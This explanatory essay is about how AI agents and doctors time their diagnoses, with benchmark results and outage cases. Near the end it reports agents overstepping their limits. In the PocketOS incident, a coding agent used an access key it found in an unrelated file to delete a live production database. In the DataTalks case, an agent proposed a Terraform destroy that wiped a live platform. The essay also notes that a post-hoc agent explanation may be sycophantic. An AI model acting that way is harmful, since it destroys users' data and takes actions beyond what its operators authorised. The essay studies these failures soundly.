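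By that standard, the chest X-ray was not useful to many of Morgan and colleagues' practitioners, because it could not change their treatment. Nearly all would give antibiotics if it was positive, and 72.5% would give them even if it was negative. If they had started from the 25–42% probability that the evidence supports, a negative result would have left a probability of 10–19%, and more of them might have withheld antibiotics.

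Testing also takes time, during which the disease progresses. One of Marx and colleagues' patients had lost mental abilities over two weeks, and on the first morning in hospital froze and twitched twice. Over the following days the doctors repeated a brain scan and took spinal fluid, and neither explained the decline. They then recorded the brain's electrical activity, which showed epilepsy, and the patient improved rapidly on medication. The twitching was a reason to run that test from the start, but the doctors ran it last.

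### What carries over to agents

AI agents don't get tired, but they make errors similar to doctors'. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), language models that interviewed simulated patients anchored on the opening findings, so anchoring doesn't require fatigue.

Unlike a doctor, an agent usually starts an incident with no memory of the last one, so recent cases can influence it only if its harness supplies them. Anthropic's first-responder Claude reads a log of past incidents before it begins. That should give it more realistic starting odds, but may also bias it towards recent causes. The published account doesn't separate the two effects.

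The dispute over bias and knowledge is easier to test on agents than on doctors. According to *Teaching Critical Thinking*, doctors' reasoning is fast and rarely documented. An agent leaves a record of its steps, and researchers can run the same model on the same case with one piece of knowledge added. The results so far lean towards Norman's side. RCAFlow did far worse on OpenRCA without its file of troubleshooting rules, and Gogleva and colleagues' models did better once they had information about what to expect under each possible cause. Merely suggesting that Chang's models reconsider made several of them abandon correct answers.

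Most of an agent's queries take seconds and hurt nobody, so an agent has much less reason than a doctor to limit testing, but false alarms are still a problem. If an agent reads all 600 or so saved outputs for one of Wang and colleagues' shop incidents, and each has a 1% chance of looking abnormal by accident, it will find about six false leads and could blame any of them. The doctor's rule of asking what a result would change is therefore still useful to an agent, even for quick, harmless queries.

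Pooling doctors' diagnoses improved accuracy largely because the doctors made different mistakes. An engineer can run nine copies of an agent more easily than a hospital can assign nine doctors to every patient, but copies of one model that read the same telemetry are likely to make the same mistakes, so nine may be little more accurate than one.

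## When models commit too early or too late

Graber and colleagues could recognise premature closure only in cases that had already gone wrong. When testing language models, researchers can mark the finding that settles a case beforehand, reveal the findings one by one, and record whether the model answers before, at or after that finding. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,050 cases from medical journals and named the benchmark MedEVM.

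### One finding at a time

Each MedEVM case has ten candidate diagnoses, one of them correct, and about 26 findings in the order they appear in the original report. After each finding, the model either waits for the next one or answers, which ends the case. If it still waits after the last finding, it fails. The instructions tell the model to wait until the findings rule out every other candidate, then answer immediately.

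The *sufficiency point* is the moment when the findings leave only one candidate diagnosis that explains them. In one case, a 56-year-old man has slowly lost hearing in an ear whose eardrum surgeons repaired 21 years earlier. The next findings include a dull, thick eardrum and brown fluid with clay-like debris behind it, which fit several candidates. The ninth finding, a tissue sample full of branching fungal threads, is the sufficiency point because only one candidate, a ball of fungus in the middle ear, explains it. A model that answers at the sixth finding has answered early, even if it guesses the fungus ball.

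Feng and colleagues ran nine models. They also ran seven of these with reasoning switched on, so the models wrote out their thinking before each decision.

| Model | Answered early | At the sufficiency point | Late | Never | Early with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79% | 18% | 3% | 1% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 37% | 10% | 18% | 99.6% |
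| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 38% | 7% | 5% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41% | 43% | 6% | 10% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 46% | 9% | 9% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% | 27% | 11% | 37% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16% | 44% | 7% | 34% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17% | 44% | 8% | 31% | not tested |

No model answered at the right moment in even half of the cases. Larger and newer models tended to answer early less often, though the trend was uneven, and the three models that answered early least often left about a third of the cases unanswered. Reasoning made almost every answer early. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 25% to 97%, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 70.5% to 28.5%.

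Feng and colleagues don't establish why reasoning has this effect. One possibility is that a model asked to think at every turn argues for some candidate and then treats its own argument as evidence. The probabilities from the six Qwen models fit this explanation. With reasoning on, the leading candidate's probability was at least 99 percentage points above the runner-up's on average, but the models were right only 11% to 38% of the time.

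The results depend on where language models marked the sufficiency point. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each read the whole case, and Feng and colleagues kept only cases in which all three chose the same finding. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 cases and judged 94% of them accurate. Their own marks typically differed by less than one finding. Even when answers within two findings of the mark counted as timely, Qwen3-8B was early in 96% of cases and the reasoning runs were early in 86% to 98%, so small marking errors can't explain the pattern.

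A bigger limitation is that MedEVM counts an answer as early if it comes before the evidence rules out the other nine candidates. That point comes on average at finding 21 of 26, partly because case reports tend to end with the test that settled the matter. A doctor should act once no further test is worth doing, which may be well before then, so an early answer is not always a bad decision. Most early answers were wrong, however. Qwen3-8B got 10.4% of them right, about what it would get by picking one of the ten candidates at random, and the best model got 47.1%.

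### What the models knew when they answered

Feng and colleagues tested whether models answered wrongly because they lacked medical knowledge. They took the cases that each model had answered early and gave it all the findings up to the sufficiency point, in a new conversation that left out its earlier answer. They then measured the probability it assigned to each candidate diagnosis. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis now ranked first in 49% to 78% of the cases it had got wrong. Most models therefore knew enough to diagnose the majority of these cases but had answered before the decisive finding arrived.

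In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues reran the same cases but made the model wait until the sufficiency point. A small program, the gate, replaced every earlier answer with "wait" and deleted the original from the conversation. From that point on, the model could answer or keep waiting, as before.

| Model | Cases answered early | Right originally | Right with the gate | Gain over all 1,050 cases |
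|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 825 | 19.4% | 67.8% | 38.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 371 | 32.6% | 62.3% | 10.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 166 | 45.8% | 79.5% | 5.3 points |

Across the nine models, the gate raised accuracy on the early cases by 29.6 to 48.4 points, while only 2% to 6% of these cases went from right to wrong or unanswered. Because the gate compares each model with itself on the same cases, this is the strongest evidence that answering too early caused the errors. The gate can't be used for new patients, since it relies on a sufficiency point that nobody has marked for them. A practical system has to estimate that point, as the harness that Feng and colleagues later built tries to do.

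### The same findings in a different order

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, because the likelihood ratios have the same product in any order. Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the sufficiency point and reran the cases. The outcome changed in 29% to 53% of them, depending on the model.

Some of that happened because a shuffled case tempted the model into an early answer at a different place. The more telling comparison covers the runs that reached the sufficiency point in both orders. By then the model had seen identical findings, and it gave the candidates nearly identical probabilities. Even so, the final outcomes differed in 6% to 21% of cases for eight of the models. (Qwen3-8B almost never got that far.)

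The order of the findings is probably not the only thing that affects the models' answers. When Feng and colleagues kept the findings the same and only reassigned the letters A to J among the candidates, the outcome changed in 10% to 29% of cases. In another test, they either repeated an old finding or added an irrelevant remark, such as that the weather was sunny. The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5% to 34% of comparisons, even though neither added new information. Much of the shuffling effect may therefore come from a general instability in when the models answer and what they answer.

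Feng and colleagues also tested misleading evidence in 318 cases by inserting a finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis, in a weak and a strong version. For the man with the fungus ball, the finding was an eardrum movement test that pointed to trapped fluid. When the finding came early, the strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. Some early loss is reasonable, because real evidence for a wrong diagnosis should make it more probable for a while. A strong misleading finding also did more harm than a weak one after the sufficiency point, lowering the share of cases in which the model ended by ranking the correct diagnosis first by a further 4 to 18 points. That loss is not justified, because the earlier findings have already excluded the wrong diagnosis.

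### Answering too late, or never

In a separate comparison of five models, Claude Opus 4.8 left 59.8% of the cases unanswered. Because Feng and colleagues count an unanswered case as wrong, its accuracy was 34.2%, the lowest of the five. But it was right in about 85% of the cases it answered, the highest share of the five. Qwen3.8-27B answered nearly every case and was right in about 63%.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *w* points. Opus 4.8 then averages 0.342 − 0.060*w* per case and Qwen3.8-27B averages 0.609 − 0.364*w*. Opus 4.8 scores higher once *w* exceeds about 0.9, when a wrong diagnosis does nearly as much harm as a right one does good. Many serious diseases probably meet that condition. *Safe to Stop?* (2026), a paper on agents that order medical tests, allows for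 this by letting the agent answer, continue, or defer instead of diagnosing on its own.

Opus 4.8 was also one of the three models that had marked the sufficiency points. It could pick out the decisive finding when it saw the whole case, but it usually didn't act on that finding when the findings arrived one at a time. Hindsight must have made the marking easier, as it does for people who review doctors' errors.

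The rates vary a good deal between experiments, so no single figure should be treated as a fixed property of a model. Kimi K2.6, for example, answered early in 17% of cases in the main experiment and in 50% in the baseline runs of the five-model comparison.

In MedEVM, waiting carries no penalty until the findings run out, whereas a real agent spends time and money on every query. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents gathering their own evidence with tools correctly judged when the evidence was no longer helping but kept querying. Doubling the number of calls allowed led small Qwen models that knew their budget to make 61% to 71% more calls, and they succeeded no more often. Such agents stop because they have reached their limit, largely regardless of the evidence.

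### When nobody can answer yet

The Safe-Psych benchmark, from *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), relies on psychiatrists rather than models to decide when the evidence is sufficient. It uses 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, each divided into up to five sections, from the symptoms at admission to the results of psychological tests. Two psychiatrists independently judged whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first provided enough evidence. They agreed on the section in 94% of the cases that both considered sufficient.

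Nine models then read the notes section by section. When simply asked for a diagnosis, they made most of their diagnoses before the point the psychiatrists had marked. At the first section, before the patient's history and examination, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases that called for it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. Early diagnoses were less accurate than timely ones. This is weaker evidence than the MedEVM gate provides, because the early and timely diagnoses may come from different kinds of patient.

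A prompt that told the models to ask or hold back when unsure made early diagnoses much rarer, but it also made the models miss many diagnoses that the notes supported. The same trade-off appeared when the models read the full notes. Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered insufficient. Mistral 3.1 was more cautious with those patients, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. The prompt seems to have changed how willing the models were to answer, but not how well they judged which notes were sufficient. Only about a tenth of the notes were insufficient, so the figures for that group are rough.

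Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, deleted the correct option from 250 multiple-choice questions like those in US medical licensing exams. Five models could decline to choose, but still picked a wrong option in 55% to 81% of cases, and in 53% to 82% on a similar set of African medical questions. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average rate from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on the US questions, but became less accurate on questions that did have a correct option.

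These questions don't test timing directly, since no further evidence would have produced a correct option. Handler and colleagues came closer to testing it with 861 questions written like patients' messages, some of which lacked information a doctor would need. When an incomplete question sounded harmless, the models still gave specific guidance in 73% to 96% of cases. When it contained signs of an emergency, they did so in 5% to 36%. Language models graded these replies, but the gap is too large for grading errors to explain. The models responded much better to signs of danger than to missing information, which usually comes without such signs.

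### When the agent has to ask

In all these tests, the next piece of evidence either arrived without a request or didn't exist. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) made models request it in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds: the first visit, the first week in hospital, and the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, a model could request test results one at a time before giving its diagnosis and plan.

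The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. The models obtained about 57% of the available data in each of the first two rounds but 26% in the last, often after only one or two requests, so they never saw the genetic results that guide treatment. Models that obtained more of the data scored higher (correlation 0.69). This doesn't prove that requesting more data would raise a given model's score, because a stronger model may both request more and reason better.

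Of 323 runs that began with a wrong or only partly right diagnosis, 66% still lacked a fully correct one at the end. About half of the 307 runs that began with a correct diagnosis also ended without one, usually because the model had the right disease but failed to name the exact genetic subtype, which only the last round required. The falling scores therefore reflect a harder question as well as anchoring on early mistakes.

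The models' written reasoning gave little warning that they had committed too early or too late. On a rubric designed for doctors, 91% of the reasoning records counted as high quality, and a search found recognised errors such as anchoring in only 9%. A supervisor who reads a well-argued diagnosis can't easily see which tests the model never requested.

Asking more questions doesn't always lead to a correct diagnosis. CLIMB, a benchmark by Kesmen and colleagues, simulates patients with one to four conditions at once and lets the model ask up to 20 questions. None of the six models named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of consultations. The models asked patients with four conditions hardly any more questions than patients with one.

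Kesmen and colleagues then forced GPT-5.6 to continue past the point where it would have stopped. After 20 questions it had found an average of 1.3 conditions in patients with two and 1.9 in patients with four, and the extra questions had mostly added wrong diagnoses. The MedEVM gate worked because the decisive finding was certain to arrive, whereas in CLIMB the model chose the questions and kept asking about whatever the opening complaint had suggested. GPT-5.6 found a patient's second condition 51% of the time if the opening mentioned symptoms that both conditions cause, compared with 37% if the symptoms pointed only to the first. A simple decision tree, which always asked the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, learned more from fewer questions. The failed root-cause runs that went on longer than the successful ones probably also made many queries in the wrong place.

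### Asking for the facts that matter

The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it investigates. The Ask2Decide benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* instead measures how many of the facts that could change a decision are uncovered by the agent. Its 43 planning tasks include routing vehicles and scheduling nurses. An operator knows the facts missing from the agent's records but answers only specific questions, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals none of them.

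A solver first gives every plan a loss. The best plan has a loss of 0, a plan that can't work has a loss of 1, and any other plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best. The regret of a hidden fact is then:

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Suppose the shortest plan covers 100 km if vehicle 1 may return as late as 11:40, and 135 km if it has to be back by 10:00. The 100 km plan fails if the limit is 10:00, so the safest choice for an agent that doesn't know the limit is the 135 km plan. That plan is optimal under the early limit but 35% too long under the late one, so the regret is 0.35. If the same plan were best under both limits, the regret would be 0.

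Unlike the value of information, regret depends only on the worse of the two possibilities, not on how likely each one is. The solver therefore needs no probabilities, but a far-fetched possibility counts as much as a likely one.

Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In one task, the early return of vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, and 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. The ride limit looks useless by itself, like each of the two labels that identify the fault only together.

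The control facts have the same form as the facts that matter, but they don't affect the best plan. For example, vehicle 2's 10:40 return deadline sounds as important as the limit on vehicle 1. An agent that works out what its plan depends on should ask about vehicle 1 more often than about vehicle 2.

The four models tested showed little preference for learning the facts that mattered over the controls. By the time they submitted their first plan, the three that asked questions regularly had learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the controls. With only 43 tasks, the uncertainty ranges for the two shares overlap for each of these three models. On 17 larger tasks, even this small preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the controls.

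When the models received every hidden fact at the start, 5% to 28% of their plans couldn't work, compared with 58% to 98% of their first plans when they had to ask for those facts. If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice, which rescued many tasks. Revisions cut the average loss of GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked less than one question per task, from 0.98 to 0.62. Because a rejection reveals that something is wrong, the benchmark uses the first plan to evaluate an agent's questions. An engineer's failed repair also reveals that something is wrong, but it harms customers. These are planning tasks with a simulated operator, so the percentages may not carry over to diagnosis.

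### Three causes of bad timing

An agent can commit to a diagnosis at the wrong time because its confidence is wrong, because it can't tell what information is missing, or because training has given it a habit of answering. Each cause needs a different fix.

Confidence is easy to mix up with sufficiency. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability that a particular answer is correct. Sufficiency is whether the evidence excludes the other answers. In a flu epidemic, a doctor may rightly be 90% sure that a feverish patient has flu before any finding has excluded meningitis. MedEVM's results suggest that confidence misses some signs of a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to spot wrong answers from how much of the evidence had arrived and how confident the diagnosing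 model was. Given one wrong and one right answer, it rated the wrong one as riskier 84.5% of the time. Adding how inclined the diagnosing model was to answer and how much its beliefs had swung raised this to 87.9%, a small but real gain.

Poorly calibrated confidence best explains why the Qwen models commit too early with reasoning on. A model that gives its leading candidate nearly all of the probability, like the agent that was 98% sure of a surge in demand, can estimate that another finding has no value. Correcting the probabilities would give it a reason to gather more evidence. Larger models aren't necessarily better calibrated. Hu and colleagues cite a study of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in which calibration did not improve with size.

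Poor judgement of what information is missing better explains the blood-cancer cases and the Ask2Decide results. A well-calibrated agent might know that it is only 60% sure and still not know that a genetic test, or the return time of vehicle 1, would settle the question. To know that, it needs to work out what it would observe under each possible cause, which was also what Gogleva and colleagues' models found hardest to do without help.

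DeepSeek-V4-Flash may answer early out of habit. With reasoning on, its leading candidate was on average only 36 points ahead of the runner-up, so it was far less sure of itself than the Qwen models. Yet it answered early in 97% of cases, even though its own probabilities gave it good reason to wait. Hu and colleagues suggest that such a habit could come from training on scores that reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or no answer scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while not answering earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead lost 4 points, the formula for the doctor's treatment threshold would apply, and guessing would beat not answering only above an 80% chance of being right.

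*DoGBench* (2026), a paper on agents that write documentation, cites a test in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning also answered before they had sufficient evidence, in 76.5% of runs. None of these studies compares a model before and after such training, so the link between the training and early answers is an inference. Training or instructions can also make a model more reluctant to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 chose an option in 81% of Handler and colleagues' unanswerable exam questions, but its successor left most of the MedEVM cases open despite an instruction to answer as soon as the evidence allowed.

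An engineer can find out which cause affects a particular agent. Comparing the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy reveals overconfidence. To test for the other two causes, she can start a fresh conversation with the evidence the agent had when it committed and ask which explanations remain possible and what observation would separate them. If the model can't name such an observation, it lacks the knowledge to identify the missing evidence. If it names the right query immediately, the agent had that knowledge and didn't act on it. Then instructions to think harder are unlikely to help much, and the harness may have to make the decision. The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* did better when the harness stopped them based on their own judgements.

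## Probes that change the system and actions that cannot be undone

Reading a cache hit rate or a patient's notes doesn't change the server or the patient. Some diagnoses can't be settled by reading records, because the possible causes would produce the same records and differ only in what happens when someone changes the system.

Suppose an online shop's payments start failing at 14:00, the same minute that its engineers released a new version of the cart program and its payment company changed its own service. Either change could produce the same failed calls and log messages, so reading more of them wouldn't change the odds. But if the engineers restore the old version, the failures should stop if the release caused them and continue if the payment company did. Suppose the chance of recovery within ten minutes is 95% if the release is at fault and 5% if it isn't. Recovery in that time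 would then have a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of the release being the cause.

### Acting to learn and acting to achieve

In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) distinguish *pragmatic* actions, which bring someone closer to a physical goal, from *epistemic* actions, which uncover information or make thinking easier. Their evidence comes from Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill rows.

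If Tetris players turned a shape only to fit it into place, a shape with four orientations would need 1.5 turns on average. Players turned their shapes more than that, sometimes before they could see the whole shape. Turning a shape as it enters the screen reveals its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds early, and players did this more often when the visible part could belong to several shapes. Turning a shape on the screen can also take as little as 100 milliseconds, while imagining the turn takes an estimated 800 to 1,200, based on a pilot test of three players. In a later paper, *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that players take back a larger share of their moves as they improve, so a move that someone later undoes is not necessarily a mistake.

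Putting the old cart program back can serve both purposes, because it may restore payments and the result helps identify the cause. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) apply the distinction to language-model agents. An agent that isn't ready to decide can acquire missing evidence, transform evidence into a more useful form, or create a situation that produces new evidence. They call only the last of these "probing", and an engineer does it when intervening to test a cause.

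One paper points out that an agent's command doesn't show why the agent ran it. An agent might restart a program to test a theory or just to get it working, and the log entry would be the same. The paper recommends recording the pending decision, the evidence before and after the action, and the change in evidence that the agent expected. It doesn't test this recommendation in an experiment, but the record would be useful in diagnosis. An agent that wrote down beforehand what a restart should do under each cause would find it harder to count any recovery as proof.

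### Four ways to test a cause by changing something

Undoing a release tests whether the fault depends on something in the new version. Packt's *Real-World SRE*, a handbook for on-call engineers, advises finding what has changed and reverting it before looking for the bug. Reverting takes a few minutes and removes everything else in the release, which may include a security fix. It may be impossible if the new version has already changed the format of the stored data. Reverting also restarts the programs involved, so if the fault disappears, the restart may have fixed it. Engineers can check this by restarting one server without changing its version.

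Restarting a program tests whether the fault comes from something it has built up in memory since it started, such as a stuck connection. A restart is quick, but it interrupts requests in progress and erases memory that might have shown what was wrong. On Claude's servers, it could also empty the KV cache and cause the kind of outage that Palcuie has repeatedly had to explain.

Diverting a share of traffic lets engineers compare two versions at the same time. Suppose they send 5% of requests to servers running the old version. If 10% of requests fail on the new version and 1% on the old one, a sample of 1,000 requests from each will contain about 100 failures and 10. A repair at the payment company would help both groups, so it couldn't explain the difference. The engineers must keep the servers in both groups equally busy, because otherwise a fault that appears only under load may vanish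 from the smaller group whichever version it runs.

Reproducing the fault in a copy of the system tests whether the suspected cause is enough to produce it, without putting customers at risk. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook, notes that engineers can use riskier techniques there than on the live system. However, this requires running a second system, and the copy lacks the real customers and the history that led up to the fault, so a failure to reproduce it is weak evidence against the suspected cause.

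Any intervention can distort the tests that follow it. Google gives the example of turning on detailed logging to investigate a slow service. The logging may slow the service further, and the engineer then can't tell whether the original problem is getting worse. An engineer who changes one thing at a time and notes each change can return the system to its earlier state.

### Why recovery does not prove the cause

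Suppose a service is slow, and an engineer considers three causes equally likely: a memory leak (a bug that makes a program use more and more memory), a stuck database connection, or a passing surge in demand. She restarts the program. The chances below that the service recovers within ten minutes are illustrative.

| Cause | Chance of recovery after a restart | Probability if the service recovers | Probability if it doesn't |
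|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 95% | 40% | 8% |
| Stuck connection | 90% | 38% | 15% |
| Passing surge | 50% | 21% | 77% |

If the service recovers after a restart, the probability of a leak rises only from 33% to 40%, because a restart also clears a stuck connection and a surge often ends on its own. If the service stays slow, the engineer learns much more, because a leak becomes unlikely.

A fault can outlast its original cause, as it did on Lu and colleagues' overloaded server. An engineer who removes that cause and sees no improvement may therefore wrongly rule it out.

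Doctors face the same difficulty when they try a treatment to see whether a patient has the disease it treats. *Diagnosis using "test of treatment"* (Glasziou, Rose and colleagues, 2009) gives accuracy figures for prescribing acid-reducing drugs to test for reflux. In five trials combined, 78% of patients with reflux improved, but so did 46% of those without it. The likelihood ratio of an improvement is 0.78 / 0.46, or 1.7, which raises a 50% probability of reflux to only 63%. If the patient doesn't improve, the probability falls from 50% to 29%.

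Many illnesses get better by themselves, so patients can improve on the wrong treatment. They may also report feeling better because they expect to. The review *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* adds that people usually seek care when their symptoms are worse than average, so the next measurement will probably be better whatever the doctor does. The same can happen when engineers step in, because they also tend to do so when the graph looks worst.

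Some improvements after a treatment give almost no information about the cause. *Can chest pain relief by nitroglycerin predict active CAD?* (2005) covers 459 emergency patients with chest pain who received nitroglycerin, a drug that widens blood vessels. Relief meant a drop in pain of at least half after one dose, and 181 patients (39%) had it. Relief did not predict whether a patient had active coronary artery disease. This result may not apply to people with long-standing, stable chest pain. An editorial published with the study maintained that their response to nitroglycerin is still useful evidence, according to Sadovsky's summary for family doctors.

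A stronger test withdraws the treatment and reintroduces it. Glasziou and colleagues describe a patient who thought the drug theophylline was making their asthma worse. The patient spent three periods on the drug and three on a placebo, and the trial confirmed this. If the drug had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that the three worst periods were all on the drug. In another case, a patient put vitamin E on some diseased fingernails and left the others untreated, which is the same design as diverting a share of traffic.

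An engineer can switch a suspect feature off, on and off again, much as the more successful agents in Gogleva and colleagues' study both boosted and suppressed the causal gene. Deliberately bringing back a fault harms customers, so engineers usually do it in a copy of the system or for a small share of traffic.

### Restore first or diagnose first

Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should first make the system work as well as it can, and resist the instinct to start by looking for the root cause. They can send traffic to healthy machines, drop some of the traffic or switch off parts of the service. Google compares this to the rule that a pilot in an emergency must fly the airplane before troubleshooting. It also advises saving logs and other evidence while restoring service.

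Trying to restore service before finding the cause often saves time, even if the attempt is quite likely to fail. Suppose undoing the latest release takes 5 minutes and has a 60% chance of restoring service, while finding the cause takes 20 minutes and repairing it takes another 5.

- restore first: 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 15 minutes of outage on average
- diagnose first: 20 + 5 = 25 minutes

With these figures, restoring first is better if the undo has more than a 20% chance of working, provided that a failed attempt does no damage and leaves the evidence intact.

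Google engineers applied the policy when an application became almost ten times slower for no obvious reason. A developer noticed that calls to one data-storage function had increased at the same time, which suggested a badly organised database. The engineers then found that images were also loading more slowly, although the application doesn't fetch images from that database, so the correlation was spurious. The customer had a public launch the following week, so the engineers stopped looking for the cause and recommended more powerful machines, which reduced the delay to an acceptable level.

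The team later found that a security scanner had been testing the application, and an old bug had turned the scanner's visits into thousands of access records that the program had to check on every request. More powerful machines had helped even though a shortage of machines had not caused the fault. If the team had taken the improvement as proof of a capacity problem, it would have stopped looking too soon.

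Diagnosing first makes more sense when restoring service destroys the evidence and the fault keeps returning. Suppose an outage comes back every week, and a restart always ends it in 5 minutes but erases the memory that would reveal the cause. If a proper diagnosis would extend one outage to 25 minutes, five restarts cause the same downtime, and each later week adds 5 minutes. Saving a copy of the program's memory before the restart might take 2 minutes. If the copy is enough to find the cause, the outage lasts 7 minutes and the diagnosis can be done after service is restored.

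Diagnosis should also come first if nobody is being harmed yet, or if the quick repair for one cause would make another cause worse. But doing nothing can also cause harm. Google advises freezing the system when a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, even though that stops the service, because the service can be restored later but the data may not be. The restore-first policy therefore depends on having a reversible repair.

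### How sure an agent must be before an irreversible action

The value-of-information calculation needs no new rule for irreversible actions, but the numbers change drastically. Take a probe that costs 2 minutes and always reveals whether an action would be a mistake. Acting unchecked costs, on average, the chance of a mistake times the cost of the mistake. So acting unchecked is justified only if:

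chance of a mistake < cost of the probe / cost of the mistake

| Cost of a mistake | Act unchecked only if the chance of a mistake is below |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes (the wrong repair in the cache case) | 4% |
| 1,440 minutes (a day without the service) | 0.14% |
| 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days) | 0.04% |

Few agents could show that they meet the last threshold, an error rate below 0.04%. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if an agent makes no mistakes in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. An agent would therefore need about 7,500 similar actions without a mistake to establish a rate below 0.04%. An agent that reports 99% confidence before deleting a database should still check, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because a 1% chance of error is well above the threshold.

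The formula covers mistakes about the action as well as the cause. An engineer may be right that a full disk stopped a program and still delete the wrong files.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

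According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software, when a login failed because of a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the access key it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key for managing web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent then deleted the volume, which held the live database, with a single command that took nine seconds.

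When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It said it hadn't checked whether the volume was shared between environments or read Railway's documentation. If this is accurate, the agent made two untested assumptions, that removing the volume would fix the login and that the volume mattered only to staging. Looking up what used the volume would have tested the second assumption, which led to the damage, without changing anything. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. Counting only those 30 hours, a two-minute check was worth making unless the chance of a mistake was below about 0.1%.

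The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the database and PocketOS got all its data back, according to Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate backups for disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary ones look unavailable. Its web dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the route the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too.

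Railway's account independently confirms what Crane says about the command, the key found on the user's machine, the key's access to the whole account and the recovery. The two accounts disagree about the keys. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that Crane later accepted some of the blame, telling critics that PocketOS's mistake was "having a production key on our computer".

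The agent's reasons have much weaker support. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, calls Crane's account "not wholly reliable" because it relies so heavily on the agent's explanation of itself. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* adds that agents can be sycophantic, and that a model produces such an explanation from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The explanation is also a causal diagnosis, which the agent wrote after learning the outcome and in reply to an upset user. Crane published the command and the explanation but not the full trajectory, which would show what the agent had looked up before it acted.

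### DataTalks and Replit

Two months earlier, an agent deleted a live system while a person was watching. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev (2026) describes losing the platform behind DataTalks.Club, which held two and a half years of students' coursework. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a file listing what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started creating duplicates. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process.

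Claude Code began deleting the duplicates one by one. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied over the old file, and the agent put it in place of the current one without his noticing. The agent then said that it would be cleaner to have Terraform destroy everything it had created. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it go ahead. But the old file described the live platform, so Terraform deleted the live platform, along with its automatic backups. Amazon, the hosting company, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

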